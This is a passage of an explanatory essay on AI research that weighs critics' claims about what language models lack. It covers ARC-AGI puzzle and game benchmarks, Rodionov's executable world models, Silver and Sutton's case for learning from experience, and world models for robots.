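5. The test grid contains a U-shaped wall that is open at the top. One program fills the U and the other leaves it black. A third agent, the refiner, inspects both solutions and decides on the answers to submit.

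Both programs fit the examples perfectly, so in the last step the refiner has to judge which rule the puzzle's designer probably had in mind. Running the programs eliminates wrong guesses, but a language model produces the guesses and makes the final choice.

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Frieder's agents try a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which they can still read after the model's input fills up and is cleared. The system never adjusts its weights on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics chip.

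Systems without any neural network show how much the learned guesses contribute. The solver in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) evolves sets of rules, and it solved 110 of 400 evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 but did much worse on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, present AlexNot, which searches for the program that best compresses the examples. The two kinds of system have these scores on ARC-AGI-2:

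| System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Program search with no neural network | 13.33% (public puzzles) |
| AlexNot with NVARC, the neural winner of 2025 | Both solvers together | 31.53% (contest leaderboard) |
| Frieder's system | A language model writes and tests programs | 87.22% (contest leaderboard) |

AlexNot needs 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and $0.000035 per puzzle, so program search can be very cheap when it works. The puzzle sets differ, but not enough to explain a gap of more than 50 points. These results support the part of Chollet's case that calls for a network to guide the search. They give less support to the expectation that hand-built symbolic machinery would do most of the solving.

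### Learning from consequences

David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", think the main problem is the source of the data. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can make a machine competent at many things but probably not superhuman at most of them. Developers are running out of high-quality human text, and no text contains discoveries that people haven't made yet. Silver and Sutton imagine training an AI on what people thought 300 years ago. It might reason about physics in Newton's terms, and more text from the same period would not help it improve on them. People moved beyond Newton by making predictions and finding that some were wrong.

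Silver and Sutton propose four changes:

- An agent should live in one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, instead of starting again with each conversation.
- It should act on the world through computers, instruments and robots, and observe the results directly.
- Its rewards should come from what happens and not from an expert's opinion of its plan.
- It should learn its own ways of reasoning and planning, which need not resemble human thought.

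For example, if a user asks a fitness assistant to help them get fitter, a neural network could turn the request into a reward score based on resting heart rate, sleep and steps. The assistant learns which advice improves the score. If its advice gets the user to take more steps but feel worse, the user can complain, and the network changes how it calculates the score. The assistant learns mostly from measurements, with a little human feedback to guide it.

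Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trying out arguments in a proof checker. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has since taken language models much further in mathematics, as Silver and Sutton would have expected.

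Such practice gives quick feedback, but real life often doesn't. If each attempt took six months to produce a result, 100 million attempts would take 50 million years. A million agents working in parallel would still need 50 years. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents learn world models so they can plan without trying everything in the real world, but those models would have to predict the slow consequences accurately.

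A system also has to learn something from its long experience that carries over to new situations. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests this with long series of puzzles and games. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro used 37% less effort than a copy without its memories on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it had already seen, and 13% less on games it had already seen. On new puzzles and games it used no less effort than the copy, which suggests that it had remembered particular tasks without getting better at that kind of task.

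That is a poor result for an agent meant to acquire skills over a working lifetime. But the researchers tried only lightweight methods on these harder tasks, so the finding doesn't rule out methods that retrain the network as it works. Silver and Sutton's position would be much weaker if those methods also failed to help with new tasks, no matter how long the stream of experience.

### Does a machine need a body?

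The argument for giving AI a body is that some knowledge, such as how firmly to hold an egg, hardly appears in text or video. A robot with force sensors can learn it by squeezing eggs. The idea has attracted people who worked on language models. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who had studied language models for more than seven years when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end.

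Current robot models choose their movements in two main ways. A policy directly maps what the robot sees to motor commands, and usually learns to do this by imitating recordings of people operating the robot. It reacts quickly but doesn't consider alternatives. A planner uses a world model to compare possible actions, which is slower. *LeWAM* (2026) combines the two by training one network both to predict the next embedding and to generate actions. The network generates an action by starting from random numbers and turning them step by step into a plausible movement. The robot can carry out that movement immediately, or generate several and use the network's predictions to pick the best.

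Long tasks need coarser planning. A robot that makes coffee sends thousands of motor commands, too many to search through one by one. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) therefore treats a whole skill as a single action. The model predicts what the scene will look like after the robot has picked up the cup, without predicting every arm position along the way. The planner uses both symbolic and learned descriptions, so one robot can combine two of the critics' proposals.

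V-JEPA 2 is among the best results for robots, but it does not fit well with the claim that a machine must learn through its own body. It was trained mostly on internet video and then needed only a modest amount of robot data. If later models follow this pattern, robots could learn most of what they need from video. The claim would be stronger if models trained on video kept failing at tasks that depend on touch, such as separating an egg, until they had a lot of practice with a real hand.

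A stronger version of the claim is that abstract thought also depends on having a body. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against that. Whether general intelligence requires a body then depends partly on the definition. Ng's includes learning to drive a truck, while a definition limited to work on a computer would leave out most of what is hard for robots.

### Language models that build world models

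In 2025, the four proposals seemed clearly different from language models. A year later, language models were writing programs, testing them against experience and planning with them.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), a language model writes each game's rules as a Python program that has to predict the next screen after any action. Suppose the program predicts that the right-arrow key always moves the block. The agent presses the key when the block is next to a wall, and the block stays where it is. A checker compares the predicted screen with the real one, finds the difference and stops the plan. The agent then adds walls to the program and reruns every past move to check that the new version predicts them all correctly. It also has to simplify the program regularly by replacing special cases with general rules, because a program that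 only lists past events can't predict new ones.

With GPT-5.5, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games. A difficult game could take it about 48 hours, whereas people usually need only minutes.

Other teams soon did better with similar ideas. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models identify the objects on the screen, write the rules as a program and use that program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games this way, up from 13.3% in the standard harness. The higher score is somewhat inflated because the team used more reasoning effort to rerun every game on which the model scored below 80%, and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

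These gains suggest that an explicit, testable model of the game was what the language models had been missing. Rodionov then tested which parts of his design mattered, in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). He compared four versions of the agent:

| Version | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Textual | Describe the game's rules in words |
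| Executable | Also write the rules as a program |
| Simplification | Also simplify the program regularly |
| Verification | Also reproduce every past screen exactly |

With GPT-5.5, the textual version did better than the executable one. Writing a program didn't help by itself, and maintaining it took effort that the agent could have spent on the game. The verification version always came first, sometimes only narrowly, but used far more resources. Using a stronger model or a higher reasoning effort often made more difference than switching versions. Each combination played each game only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

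At maximum effort, the textual agent using GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov concludes that a model this strong doesn't need the extra requirements, although verification still produced higher scores and worked at lower effort. He cautions that the games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out. The textual agent could still write and run short programs, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can do without code.

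### Were the critics right?

One reading is that these researchers were right about what was missing. Chollet and Marcus asked for systems that form an explicit hypothesis, check it exactly and revise it. Frieder's agents do this using a Python interpreter, which is a symbolic system. LeCun asked for models that predict the consequences of an action before taking it, and Rodionov's agent does that with a program instead of an embedding. Silver and Sutton asked for learning from the environment's response, which is how all these agents discover the rules of a game. Much of the improvement came from adding such parts around a language model without changing its weights.

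The other reading is that no new design was needed. The network in each of these systems is still a language model, and it uses the same files and programming tools as a human programmer. Nobody had to invent a special rule language for it or connect a symbolic reasoner to its layers. ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra supports this reading better than Rodionov's experiments do. Astra devised its own symbolic rules for each game and scored nearly perfectly. Its only help was better memory, with no verifier and no requirement to build a world model. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had needed much more elaborate systems to do comparably well on easier games.

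The first reading is more convincing about what an intelligent system has to do, and the second about how to build one. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "refinement is intelligence" but that AGI still needed new ideas. Language models turned out to be able to learn refinement themselves for unfamiliar games. Silver and Sutton (2025) are hard to place on either side because they wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a sufficient foundation.

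LeCun's objection has held up best because the games barely test it. Their screens are so simple that a short program can predict the next one exactly. No short program can do that for a kitchen camera's next picture, which includes details such as shadows, steam and spilled milk. A robot needs a model that ignores most of these details, and JEPA provides one.

A fair test would give a JEPA and a robot model built on a language model the same recordings, computing power and chores, in kitchens that neither had seen. If the language-based model did as well and reacted as fast, there would be little reason left to call language models a dead end. If it did much worse and more training didn't close the gap, that would be much stronger evidence for a different design than any grid puzzle result could be.
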